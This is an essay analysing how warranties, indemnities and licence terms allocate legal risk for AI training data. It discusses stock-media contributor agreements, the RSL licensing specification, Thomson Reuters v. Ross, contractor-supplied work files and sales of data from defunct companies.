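None of these promises is limited to what the contributor knows, so a filmmaker who innocently bought a stolen soundtrack has broken the first one. The contributor also agrees to indemnify Pond5, its distributors and its customers against any third party's claim that "if proven" would amount to a breach. Because of the words "if proven", the contributor has to pay for defeating groundless claims too, which deals with the problem in the Loew's case. The agreement sets no cap on this indemnity, but it caps Pond5's total liability to a contributor at $1,000, apart from sums expressly due under the agreement. Pond5 may screen uploads,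 but it does so "as a courtesy only" and accepts no liability for anything it misses.

The agreement also makes an exception to privity by naming Pond5's customers as third-party beneficiaries of the warranties, so customers can enforce the warranties without having signed anything with the contributor. A developer that licenses a Pond5 clip can therefore sue the person who uploaded it, a right that someone who downloads a dataset from Hugging Face normally lacks.

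The contributor is unlikely to have much money. Suppose Pond5 licenses 100,000 clips to a developer for $1 million and divides the contributors' share equally. Contributors receive 20% of dataset revenue, compared with 30% or 40% for ordinary video sales, so each clip earns $2 and a contributor with 50 clips earns $100. If one of those clips infringes a registered copyright, minimum statutory damages are ordinarily $750, more than seven times what the contributor earned, before any lawyer's fees. Pond5 may withhold a contributor's earnings as security when a claim arrives, but in this example they total only $100.

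The contributor's duty to keep records may be more useful to Pond5. Contributors must retain records of how they made each clip, along with any releases (signed consents from the people who appear in it), and let Pond5 inspect them on reasonable notice. This is a promise about conduct, and Pond5 can check whether the contributor kept it. By Shavell's reasoning, even a contributor with no savings has some reason to keep it, if only because Pond5 can remove the clips of anyone who doesn't.

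### What the library's customers get

Shutterstock began selling datasets in 2021 and later announced a six-year agreement to supply OpenAI with training data (Shutterstock, 2023). Shutterstock (2024) tells contributors on a help page that it put their existing work into datasets under a general clause that let it develop new features and products. Starting in January 2023, contributors could opt out, but only of future datasets. Buyers may use the content only to train models and must keep it secure.

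Shutterstock never gives dataset buyers the full model releases, although it may pass on the age, gender or ethnicity recorded in them. A developer therefore can't check for itself that the people in the pictures consented, and has to rely on whatever Shutterstock warrants. Shutterstock's help page covers royalties and opt-outs in some detail but doesn't mention any warranty to buyers.

Pond5's ordinary media licences suggest how a library might price such a promise. Pond5's *Individual and Extended Licenses* lists $15,000 of indemnity with the basic licence and $250,000 with the business one, and *Licensing Options* says larger customers can negotiate the amount. Before calculating the contributor's share, Pond5 also keeps part of the extra fee for an extended licence as a "Legal Guarantee Fee" to cover its self-insurance costs. In effect, Pond5 sells the customer insurance with a fixed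 limit and keeps an uncapped claim against the contributor. For most customers, a company's promise of $250,000 is worth more than an unlimited promise from a freelance filmmaker, but $250,000 would cover only half of one per cent of the $50 million claim in the bread example.

Developers and large publishers negotiate training licences individually. According to Lebowitz and Lewis (2024), in *Generative AI Contracting in the Media Industry*, the buyer usually seeks warranties that the seller has the necessary rights, that the content infringes nobody's intellectual property, and that the seller has obtained any consents needed to supply personal data for AI training. The buyer should also ask for quality standards and a right to reject data that fails them.

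The seller needs to exclude from its promises other people's work that happens to appear in the content. A film company may own a street scene and still have no rights in the logos on the shop fronts. Sellers also want an indemnity from the buyer in case the model produces fake videos of celebrities. Consistent with Calabresi's argument, Lebowitz and Lewis expect the outcome of the negotiation to depend on who is better placed to prevent the harm. They note that a developer can filter famous faces out of a model's output.

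Terms.Law's *AI Training Data Licensing*, a memo by a California attorney, sets out a tougher negotiating position for buyers. It adds a warranty that the seller collected the data lawfully and another that nobody in the data has opted out of its use. The attorney concedes that most sellers can't give the second without qualification, and would accept a version limited to what the seller knows. Sellers will ask to exclude claims that arise because the buyer combined the data with other data, ignored an opt-out after notice, or used the model's output in a way the contract did not foresee. The memo gives no figure for a liability cap.

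The memo's most useful proposal is that the seller hand over a provenance file, which would record where the data came from, when and how the seller collected it, how it was filtered, and which risky parts the seller removed. The attorney expects sellers to resist, and suggests that they provide a summary at signing and the full record if someone makes a claim. The memo is mainly about copyright, but a developer who found poisoned or illegal files in a dataset would need the same record to trace them.

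A public agreement on Microsoft's website for supplying training data is at the other extreme. The provider's only warranty about restrictions on the data, contractual or otherwise, is that it "is not aware of" any. Both sides promise to obey the law. The agreement does not restrict how anyone uses the trained model, so a supplier worried about hazardous data would need a different contract.

### A licence that a crawler can read

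Negotiating a license makes sense for Shutterstock and OpenAI, but not for the recipe site in the bread example and a developer that copies pages from a million sites. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is an attempt to handle such cases automatically. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* appeared in December 2025, with editors from companies including Condé Nast, Ziff Davis, Yahoo and O'Reilly Media.

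A publisher using RSL writes its terms in a short file that software can read, and can link to it from robots.txt, where websites keep instructions for crawlers. The publisher can separately permit or prohibit training, AI-generated answers and ordinary search. It can also limit the licence to certain countries or kinds of user, and set a price. In one of the specification's examples, the publisher charges $0.015 each time a crawler fetches a page.

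An optional part of the file, the legal element, holds the publisher's promises about the content. It has five possible warranties:

| Warranty | What the publisher declares |
|---|---|
| ownership | It owns the copyright or controls exclusive licensing rights |
| authority | It has authority to grant the rights in the licence |
| no-infringement | To its knowledge, the content does not infringe anyone else's intellectual property |
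| privacy-consent | It has the required consents for personal data in the content |
| no-malware | The content is free of malicious code and does not intentionally impair systems |

The publisher can also choose from four disclaimers: "as-is", "no-warranty" (no express or implied warranties), "no-liability" (no liability for damages arising from use of the content) and "no-indemnity". Finally, it can set an attestation to true, affirming that it owns, administers or has authority to assert the rights, and that it has "appropriate documentation or authority" on file.

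Only the "no-infringement" warranty is limited to what the publisher knows, and the neighbouring terms can remove that protection. Suppose the baker copied an article from a cookbook without the recipe site's knowledge. The site's no-infringement warranty would still be true. But the baker had no rights to pass on, so the site had no authority to license the article, and an "authority" warranty would be false regardless of what the site knew. A cautious publisher would give the no-infringement warranty but not the authority warranty. A publisher that selects every term makes an unqualified promise, perhaps without noticing.

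A single licence can also cover a whole website, including readers' comments and photographs bought from agencies. The publisher can write separate terms for material that has its own web address. If it doesn't, it warrants that it owns or controls the rights in everything the licence covers.

### Warranties and disclaimers in the same file

The specification's example of a legal element combines three warranties (ownership, authority and no-infringement) with two disclaimers ("as-is" and "no-liability"). The example also sets the attestation to true and includes a contact address and a link to proof from a rights registry. It is unclear what a developer could claim under this licence if the content turned out to belong to somebody else.

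The specification defines a disclaimer as something that may "qualify or negate" a warranty. It has a clear rule that a prohibition overrides a permission when a licence contains both for the same thing, but it has no such rule for a warranty that conflicts with a disclaimer, so a court would have to decide.

The three warranties probably survive the "as-is" term, although it could be read to cancel them all, leaving the publisher with no promises to keep. If a court applied American sales law by analogy, "as is" would remove only the implied warranties, and a specific express warranty would normally outlast a general disclaimer. The vocabulary also has a separate "no-warranty" term that excludes express warranties. The example doesn't use it, which suggests that "as-is" excludes less.

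Even on that reading, "no-liability" removes most of the value of the publisher's promise. Suppose a developer pays $0.015 a page for 100,000 pages, or $1,500, and 1,000 of those pages infringe registered copyrights. The copyright owners could claim at least $750,000 at the ordinary statutory minimum. If the disclaimer holds, the developer might recover the $15 it paid for the infringing pages. The cap on the publisher's promise, *C* in the earlier formula, is close to zero.

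The warranties could still help the developer in court. A statement of ownership on the publisher's website is much better evidence of good faith than the MIT label on Books3, so it could do more to reduce statutory damages. A publisher that knowingly lied about ownership might also be liable for fraud, and a disclaimer often can't exclude that liability.

RSL has a term for refusing an indemnity but none for giving one or stating a cap. A publisher that wanted to offer an indemnity would have to write it in ordinary legal prose and link to it from the RSL file. The developer would then need a lawyer to read it and would lose the speed that makes RSL attractive.

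The two sides may also not have a contract at all. The specification lets a publisher require crawlers to obtain a licence from a server before they fetch anything, and a developer whose crawler did so has good evidence of an agreement. Whether an agreement exists is much more open to dispute if the crawler only passed a line in robots.txt. In that case, to enforce the warranties, the developer must say that it accepted the licence, including the price and the restrictions. A developer that took the pages without paying and defends the copying as fair use can hardly sue the publisher for breach of warranty as well.

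Unlike Pond5's record-keeping clause, which lets Pond5 demand to see a contributor's paperwork, the RSL attestation gives a developer no right to inspect anything. The developer can write to the contact address, but a reply isn't guaranteed. The optional proof link is more promising because it can lead to a record that an independent registry maintains, though a publisher can set the attestation to true without supplying a link.

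A crawler can also follow the specification's rules for crawlers without reading the warranties. Those rules require it to interpret the parts of the file on permitted uses, prohibited uses, payment and reporting, but not the legal element, which contains the warranties. A crawler that does only what the rules require will treat a publisher that gives all five warranties the same as one that gives none, so the warranties are evidence of good data only to a buyer who reads them.

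Developers can do more than the rules require. For instance, they could program a crawler to collect only from sites that warrant ownership, which RSL's fixed vocabulary would make easy. They would also be wise to keep a dated copy of each RSL file, because publishers can change their terms at any time. A crawler must check for changes after 30 days unless the file sets another period.

### RSL and the four defects

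Four of the five warranties deal with missing rights. The vaguest is "privacy-consent", which covers only "required" consents and doesn't specify what people consented to. Someone who agreed to appear on a charity's website has not necessarily agreed to be included in a training set. The consent warranty that Lebowitz and Lewis recommend is better because it refers specifically to AI training.

No RSL warranty covers content that is illegal to possess. The person who took an abusive photograph may own the copyright in it, and the "ownership" warranty would then be true. Pond5's warranty that nobody created or obtained a clip illegally does cover such an image, but the child in the photograph cannot enforce it.

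Poisoned data is a harder case for the no-malware warranty. Poisoned text usually consists of ordinary sentences, so it isn't malicious code, but it might "intentionally impair systems", which the second half of the warranty also rules out. The specification repeatedly uses "AI systems" for the software that its licences govern, so a language model ought to count as a system. The word "intentionally" must refer to whoever wrote or planted the content, since content has no intentions. On this reading, a page that someone planted to make a model misbehave would break the warranty.

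A publisher would reply that the term is called "no-malware", and that a court should read its second half in light of its first. Malware harms the computer that opens it, whereas a poisoned page does nothing until a developer trains on it, perhaps months later. The publisher could add that the warranty has no knowledge qualifier. If it covers poisoning, a newspaper is in breach whenever a stranger plants a poisoned comment under an article, even without the newspaper's knowledge, and few newspapers can have meant to promise that.

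The publisher probably has the stronger argument if a stranger planted the text, but the developer's case is stronger if the publisher planted it deliberately. Some artists alter their pictures with Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, to damage models that train on them without permission. An artist who then licensed those pictures for training under a no-malware warranty would struggle to argue that the phrase "intentionally impair systems" did not cover them.

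Pond5's contributor agreement suits this defect better, although its drafters were presumably thinking of viruses. Its warranty covers any "mechanism or device" that would impair the use of software in any way, regardless of intent. The warranty about captions may be even more useful. One way to poison an image model is to pair pictures with false descriptions, and a false caption breaches that warranty even if the picture contains nothing resembling malware. The customer can enforce this warranty directly, which matters because the contributor's indemnity covers only outsiders' claims. But a contributor who has earned $100 could not pay to retrain a model.

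The RSL vocabulary has no term for hazardous data. A publisher of virology papers could truthfully give all five warranties even if the papers contained hazardous information. Its only standard way to control what a model learns from them is to prohibit training or limit it to certain users and countries. The specification allows extensions, so the publisher could add a term, such as a duty to test the model for dangerous biological knowledge, but software that does not recognise an extension must ignore it.

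The file's reporting element might serve the publisher better. It lets a publisher require a developer to send reports in a format that the publisher or someone else has defined. A crawler that doesn't recognise the format, or can't comply with it, must treat the use as unlicensed. A publisher could in principle define a report that includes the results of safety tests, and a developer unwilling to supply them would have no licence to train on the papers. The specification's own categories are records of use, provenance information and compliance audits, so counting safety tests as an audit would stretch the term. The requirement also wouldn't stop a developer from ignoring the file.

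### The case for RSL and its adoption so far

RSL's main advantage is that a crawler can read short files from a million websites and record what each one allowed, when negotiating with every site would be impossible. Publishers can also adopt a shared licence, which a developer accepts once to gain access to every site that uses it. Because the file normally sits on the publisher's own website, a developer can at least see that whoever controls the site wrote the terms, which Hugging Face labels don't show.

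Publishers can also embed the licence in an image or e-book, so that it is copied with the file. This could reduce the loss of licence terms that Jewitt and colleagues measured, if curators keep the embedded information. Presser's conversion of the Books3 titles to plain text would have removed it.

Few publishers have adopted the RSL standard. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, checked 502 publishers' sites in a 2026 count. Its *RSL — License* found the standard on two of them, the German newspaper Bild and The Guardian in Britain. The true number may be higher, because the count covers only sites that point to an RSL file from robots.txt, and the specification allows four other methods. Still, a developer could not build a large training set from RSL sites alone unless the number were many times higher.

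Developers have shown more interest in simpler arrangements. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a separate signal that lets publishers opt out of AI training. According to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), Anthropic's Kevin Kelley wrote the proposal after years of disputes between publishers and companies that crawl the web. Publishers now have to block each company's crawler separately. CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) describes the signal as a single instruction that would replace those commands.

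Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reported in November that Yahoo had become the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content used in AI search. The opt-out signal, by contrast, involves no payment and no promise about the content. If a publisher doesn't use the signal and a developer trains on its pages, the publisher has made no warranty, and the developer has no contract under which to recover its losses.

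## Training data made to order by contractors

A developer that scrapes or licenses data gets material that someone made for another purpose. If it needs something more specific, such as legal questions paired with good and bad answers, it can pay a contractor to write it. The developer then picks the contractor and writes the instructions, so it should have more control over the data than one that downloads an existing dataset such as RedPajama. The developer in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* got its data this way and still lost. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), the September 2026 ruling was the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training is fair use.

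### What Ross ordered and what LegalEase delivered

Ross Intelligence set out to build a search engine that would take a lawyer's question in ordinary English and find relevant passages among about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright. The software needed examples to learn which passages answer which questions. Ross first asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to use Westlaw, its legal research service. Westlaw's editors summarise the points of law in each opinion in short "headnotes". Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

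Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, a legal research company, which brought in Morae Global as a subcontractor. Judge Stephanos Bibas (2023), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, put the price at over a million dollars for about 25,000 memos, or a little more than $40 each. Each memo had one question and four to six passages from court opinions, which LegalEase rated from "great" to "irrelevant". In the appeal ruling, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the drafters had used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The "great" answer was most often the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

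Several sets of terms lay behind these memos. Ross had asked LegalEase for questions "that a lawyer would ask" and for answers quoted directly from opinions. Neither of Bibas's two opinions on the memos mentions a warranty or an indemnity from LegalEase. LegalEase had given its lawyers a guide to writing questions from headnotes, in which, according to Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, it also told them not to just copy and paste. LegalEase had itself accepted Westlaw's subscription terms, and Thomson Reuters accused it of breaking three of them:

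- a ban on transferring Westlaw's content in bulk, or in any way that could replace a Westlaw product;
- a ban on running software on the service (LegalEase had for a time used a bot to copy text);
- a ban on sharing passwords.

The two sides disagreed about how much Ross knew of these terms. Ross had tried to get its own contract with Westlaw, and an investor had sent it a copy of the terms. A Ross executive had posed as a solo practitioner to read them, and others had discussed particular clauses by email. Ross replied that much of this happened well after its dealings with LegalEase, and that it had seen only the Canadian agreement, never the one LegalEase signed. In 2023 Bibas thought there was strong evidence that Ross knew LegalEase was using Westlaw, but left a jury to decide whether Ross knew that LegalEase was infringing copyright.

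The case never went to a jury. In February 2025 Judge Bibas revised his earlier opinion after comparing the questions one by one with the headnotes and court opinions. He held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, except any whose copyright turned out to have expired, and that its use was not fair use. Neither finding depended on what Ross had known.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. She also held that Ross's use was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argues that the court got merger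 wrong, the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea if there are hardly any other ways to express it. If Hansen is right, LegalEase may have been free to copy many of the headnotes.

### Why a supplier's assurance does not bind the owner

To win a claim of direct copyright infringement, the claimant must own a valid copyright and the defendant must have copied protected parts of the work. Lawyers call this strict liability because the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. A company that trains a model can't avoid making copies. Ross stored the memos on a server, sent them to a second one, copied them onto employees' computers and fed them into its software, so Ross itself copied any Thomson Reuters wording they contained.

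Even if LegalEase had warranted in writing that every memo was original, Ross would have been just as liable, because Thomson Reuters was not a party to that contract and gave up no rights in it. The warranty would only have given Ross a claim against LegalEase. Similarly, the owner of a stolen bicycle can take it back from someone who bought it in good faith, and the buyer's claim is against the seller.

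That claim might not have covered much of the loss. If the contract had limited LegalEase to refunding faulty memos, Ross would have recovered about $90,000 for 2,243 of them. Statutory damages for the same headnotes would be at least about $1.7 million if the court counted each one as a separate work, at the ordinary minimum of $750. The court might not do so, because American copyright law generally treats the parts of a compilation as one work when setting statutory damages, and Westlaw is registered as a compilation. Bibas left that issue open. Thomson Reuters may collect little in any case, since Ross closed its service in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

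Ross also argued that any infringement was innocent. As both sides accepted, innocence can reduce damages but does not remove liability. Bibas rejected even the reduction, because the law does not allow it when the infringed work carries a copyright notice, as Westlaw's headnotes do. He did not discuss whether the memos Ross received carried one. This reasoning weakens the position of companies that trained on Books3 and might otherwise cite the dataset's MIT label as evidence of good faith, because nearly every published book has a copyright notice in its opening pages. They could reply that the statute refers to copies the defendant had access to, and that they saw only text files.

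A fair use defence, by contrast, can succeed regardless of what the supplier promised. Judge Alsup had accepted it for training on books in the Anthropic case, and a developer that bought LegalEase's memos to train a general chatbot might also win, even though Ross, a direct competitor of Westlaw, lost. Ross's software only retrieved existing text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the appeals court stressed this difference from generative AI, and that copyright lawyers expect pending cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

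The Third Circuit did not decide when a buyer is responsible for its contractor's copying, because Ross chose not to dispute that point on appeal. Rights holders usually claim either contributory infringement, which under Bibas's 2023 opinion requires the buyer to have known that the contractor was infringing, or vicarious infringement, which requires practical control over the copying. Neither claim was decided in Ross's case, but a rights holder seldom needs them against a company that has trained on the data, because the company made its own copies.

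Thomson Reuters also tried to hold Ross responsible for the Westlaw terms, which Ross had never signed. Without privity, it could not sue Ross for breach, so it accused Ross of tortious interference for inducing LegalEase to break the terms. Bibas dismissed the part of the claim about building a competing product, because federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that protect the same rights. The parts about the bot and the shared passwords survived. Without the bot and shared passwords, LegalEase would have had to buy more subscriptions or keep them for longer, so Thomson Reuters had lost fees. Ross's ignorance could help it on this claim, because Thomson Reuters must show that Ross knew the substance of the terms.

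### Files from past jobs

LegalEase's lawyers had to work from headnotes without copying them, and OpenAI later gave freelance workers a similar instruction about their employers' files. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* summarises a January 2026 Wired report that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a company that recruits people to produce training data, were asking these workers for real work from their past and current jobs. The two companies wanted the actual documents, spreadsheets, presentations, images and code, each paired with the original request, such as a manager's instruction. They preferred complex work that had taken hours or days.

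Before uploading a file, workers had to remove or disguise personal information, proprietary or confidential data, and "material nonpublic information" such as unreleased product details. OpenAI directed them to a ChatGPT-based tool called Superstar Scrubbing for help. A worker who pastes a whole file into such a tool discloses the confidential information to OpenAI before it is removed.

Suppose an accountant once valued a supermarket chain's bakeries for a consulting firm and now wants to upload the spreadsheet as training data. The accountant can easily delete the chain's name, but must also decide whether the number of shops in each town would identify the chain, whether three-year-old profit margins are still secret, and whether the firm's valuation method is proprietary. The file may also contain a hidden sheet with the bakers' salaries. The right answers depend partly on the accountant's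 confidentiality agreement with the firm, and partly on the firm's agreement with the supermarket, which the accountant may never have read.

Even perfect scrubbing would not change who owns the copyright in the spreadsheet. Under American law, an employer normally owns what its employees write as part of their jobs, so the copyright belongs to the consulting firm. If "proprietary" data includes everything the employer owns, the accountant would have to delete the whole file. An AI company that copies the spreadsheet is in the same position as Ross and needs either the firm's permission or a fair use defence.

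In Wired's report, Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, objected that OpenAI was trusting contractors to decide what is confidential and was taking a great risk that trade secrets would get through. According to the report, scrubbing can miss information that is embedded in a file or obvious from its context, particularly in code. OpenAI declined to comment.

Wired found it unclear what warranties the workers gave or whether anyone audited the files. A contract for such a programme might include this clause:

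> The contractor has the right to submit the work, has removed all confidential information from it, and will indemnify the company against claims by any former employer or client.

The accountant would break the first of these promises by uploading the spreadsheet, however carefully they had kept the second.

The clause could still help the AI company against a claim over trade secrets. Under American federal law, a company that obtains someone else's trade secret is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the supplier was breaching a duty to keep the secret. A signed assurance is some evidence that the company had no reason to know. The evidence is weaker if the company had asked for files from past jobs, since many employees have signed agreements not to share such files.

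| Claim against the buyer | Does the buyer's knowledge matter? | What the contractor's assurance does for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copyright infringement | No, except to the amount of damages | Nothing against the owner, but it may support a claim against the contractor |
| Contributory infringement | Yes, the buyer must know of the infringement | Helps to show that the buyer did not know |
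| Vicarious infringement | No, the tests are profit and practical control | Very little |
| Inducing a breach of contract | Yes, the buyer must know the substance of the contract | Helps, unless the buyer had seen the terms |
| Misuse of trade secrets | Yes, though reason to know is enough | Helps, unless the circumstances were suspicious |

### What a freelancer's promise is worth

A freelancer's indemnity, like that of any supplier with little money, offers weak protection against large claims. Suppose 1,000 workers upload files, and each worker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $5 million claim. The AI company should expect one claim on average. If a typical worker has $20,000 in savings, taking all of that money would cover only 0.4% of the claim.

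The company can more easily refuse to pay for a suspicious file or stop giving the worker assignments. Either threat could make workers more careful, but only if someone looks at the files. A worker who expects no inspection has a reason to delete too little, because the buyer wants realistic examples and every deletion makes a file less realistic.

An indemnity from the firm that recruits the workers could be worth much more than one from the workers themselves. Mercor, a rival of Handshake AI, pairs engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts with AI developers. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers and reports that investors valued the company at $10 billion in its previous funding round. Although a valuation isn't cash, Mercor could pay a claim that would ruin any of its workers. How much its indemnity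 would cover depends on the cap and exclusions in its contracts with developers, which are private.

According to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues that the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee. That is a reasonable defence of paying a banker to explain how to value a company, since people take their skills with them when they change jobs, but a poor defence of uploading the bank's spreadsheet. It also doesn't cover everything an employee remembers, because a memorised customer list can be a trade secret. Foody conceded that at Mercor's scale it was possible "there are things that happen".

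Mercor has also advertised for a start-up's co-founder or chief technology officer who "can authorize access" to a large codebase in commercial use. Such a person is more likely than an ordinary employee to have the authority to give permission, but may not be able to give it alone. A careful buyer would ask for the board's approval and check whether customers' contracts or outside programmers' licences restrict the code. Mercor told TechCrunch that a few chief technology officers had accepted, but would not give details of their contracts.

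### Buying the records of companies that are closing

A buyer can avoid the problem of the unauthorised employee by buying the files from the company that owns them. Developers want such records for "reinforcement-learning gyms", simulated workplaces where AI agents practise office tasks. Gizmodo, citing The Information, reports that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending up to $1 billion on these gyms. Companies that are closing down are obvious sellers, since they need money and no longer need their old messages.

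In 2026 Mercor began looking for start-ups that had failed or that other companies were buying. According to 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), Mercor wrote to Max Greenwald, chief executive of the AI start-up Warmly, eight days after Warmly announced its sale to the software company HubSpot. It offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's Slack messages, code records, Google Drive files and transcripts of staff meetings. Greenwald refused this offer and several similar ones that followed, some from other data companies.

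Other founders accept offers for their companies' data. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps start-ups close, added data sales to its services in April 2026. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a news summary of the magazine's report, reports more than 150 deals on SimpleClosure's platform. One founder, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for the code of a cryptocurrency start-up and expected perhaps $15,000 more for its workspace data. Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which buys such data, told the magazine that varied, deep conversations can make one company's Slack history worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars. Identifying details are also hard to remove from such conversations, because people identify colleagues and clients by description as well as by name.

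A warranty from a company in this position may be of little use once the company has closed. Suppose Miskell's start-up warranted that it had removed every client's confidential information, and two years later a client recognised its own data in a model's answer. By then the start-up would have paid its creditors and divided up anything left. Delaware law, which governs most American start-ups with venture capital, lets creditors sue a dissolved company for three years and sometimes recover what it paid out to shareholders. Few buyers would find it worthwhile to sue over a $40,000 dataset.

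A buyer could hold back part of the price for a year or two. Holding back a quarter of a $40,000 price would provide $10,000, which might pay a lawyer to answer the first letters. A founder could also give a personal guarantee, but is unlikely to want to, or to have much money, if the company has just failed.

Once the seller's team has left, the buyer also has nobody to ask about a doubtful file. The team knows which Slack channel discussed a client's lawsuit and which folder came from a previous employer. SimpleClosure advises founders to sell early because assets are worth most while the team can still answer questions and document what it built.

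### Who speaks for the people in the files

The employees and clients described in these files are not parties to the sale. At Warmly, the staff's meeting transcripts stayed private because one executive said no. When a start-up closes without going to court, its managers can normally agree a sale, subject to privacy law and any contracts they have signed. In the OpenAI programme, a former employer would not know that a worker had uploaded its file.

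The employees of Spirit Airlines had stronger representation. The airline stopped flying in May 2026 and sold its internal records itself, under a bankruptcy court's supervision and with no trustee in charge. The records included about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and 176,000 employee records, but no passenger records. Google won the auction in August with a bid of $10 million, against $7.5 million from Mercor. According to *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026), an account of the sale by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, an outside firm was to remove identifying details before Google received anything, but Google would choose and pay that firm.

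The flight attendants' union objected to the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google, and 121 members of Congress criticised it. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the union withdrew its objection on 9 November, after Google agreed to exclude health records, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. Google also promised not to try to identify anyone in the data, and an independent assessor chosen with the union must review the cleaned data. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that other unions had also dropped their objections.

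The employees won these terms because the sale needed a judge's approval and they had a union with lawyers. Most start-up employees have neither advantage. Unions also represent only employees, so the suppliers, passengers and job applicants who had written to Spirit's staff had to rely on thorough cleaning. A seller could give such people some protection by making them third-party beneficiaries of the buyer's promises, as Pond5 does for its customers. They would still have to learn of the sale before they could enforce those promises.

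### What the worker knows and what the buyer can check

There is a good case for asking workers to clean their own files. The accountant knows that "Project Rye" was the code name for a plan to close 40 shops, and that the sales figures on the first page had already appeared in the annual report. An outsider would probably leave in the code name and delete the harmless figures. On Calabresi's reasoning, the cleaning should go to the accountant, who can do it most cheaply. This arrangement also keeps the unedited file away from the buyer.

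Mercor's history shows why that last advantage matters. It had a data breach in spring 2026 and, Dina reports, lost Meta as a customer as a result. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous account and so only weak evidence, puts the loss at about four terabytes, including source code and video recordings. A few months later, Mercor bid $5.2 million for Spirit's records and offered to raise this to $7 million if it could have the raw data and anonymise it itself, according to 快科技's *谷歌花1000万美元买下破产公司数据 聊天记录也能成为值钱资产* (2026). Mercor would then have received the unedited emails of Spirit's staff soon after failing to protect its own data.

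Delegation works less well for details that a worker doesn't notice or has no reason to look for. Software can find hidden sheets, tracked changes, passwords in old versions of code, and names in a file's properties. It can run on the worker's own computer, so the buyer receives only the cleaned file and a record of what the software removed. A reviewer could then read a sample of the cleaned files for details that still point to a client. These steps make the worker's warranty a promise about conduct that the buyer can partly verify, like Pond5's record-keeping clause.

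Ross could also have asked for a check of the memos before paying for them. During the lawsuit, Ross's own expert paired each memo's question with the most similar headnote, and each headnote with the closest passage in the court's opinion, then rated how alike each pair was. A question that resembled the headnote much more than the opinion had probably come from the headnote. Ross could not easily have made this comparison itself, because Thomson Reuters had refused it a licence. At $5 a memo, the work would have cost $125,000, about an eighth of what Ross paid LegalEase.

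Not inspecting a contractor's work protects a buyer much less than it might hope. Inspection does carry legal risks. A buyer that finds copied text can no longer say that it didn't know, and one that supervises its contractor closely may appear to have had the control that makes it vicariously liable. Ross argued that it could not supervise LegalEase, which it described as secretive and resistant to micromanagement. But ignorance is no defence to direct infringement, the claim Ross lost. For trade secrets, a buyer that ignores obvious warnings may still have had "reason to know".

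A privacy check would miss other kinds of dangerous data. It would delete the scientists' names from a failed biotechnology company's files but leave their laboratory methods, including any that could help someone make a pathogen. A contractor who wrote misleading examples to poison a model could also pass the check, since the examples would be original and contain no secrets. With commissioned data, the buyer can at least record who wrote each example and, if one is found to be poisoned, remove everything else by that person.

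The buyer can also ask for permission from the consulting firm that owns the accountant's spreadsheet. Written permission would resolve the copyright issue and cover the firm's own confidential information, though the firm might still need the supermarket's consent. Many employers would refuse, as Greenwald did, and buyers would get fewer realistic work files. Asking only the worker produces more files partly because those entitled to refuse are not asked.

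## The indemnities that AI companies give their customers

In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all began offering business customers indemnities for their AI products. Companies that sell finished models can often pay a large claim, which is rarely true of the freelancers and failed start-ups that supplied the data. Microsoft promised to defend users of its Azure OpenAI Service against copyright suits over the output and to pay any adverse judgments. Adobe makes a similar promise to some business customers about images from its Firefly models.

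These companies have ample assets, and they generally don't cap this indemnity. How much risk it moves therefore depends on which claims it covers and how easily a customer can lose the protection.

### Output, training data and the terms compared

If the supermarket's cooking assistant repeats two pages of a cookbook, the publisher can sue the supermarket over that output. A publisher can also object to the training itself, even if no answer repeats a sentence of its book. Google Cloud's *Service Terms* contain a separate indemnity for each kind of claim. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover both in a single indemnity, which extends to the data Anthropic used to train the model.

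OpenAI is less explicit. The May 2025 version of its Services Agreement covers claims that "the Services infringe any third-party IP Right" and does not mention training data. A customer could argue that a model trained on pirated books is itself an infringing service, and OpenAI could answer that any infringement happened during training. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, add coverage for claims over output. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* describes Microsoft's promise as covering output.

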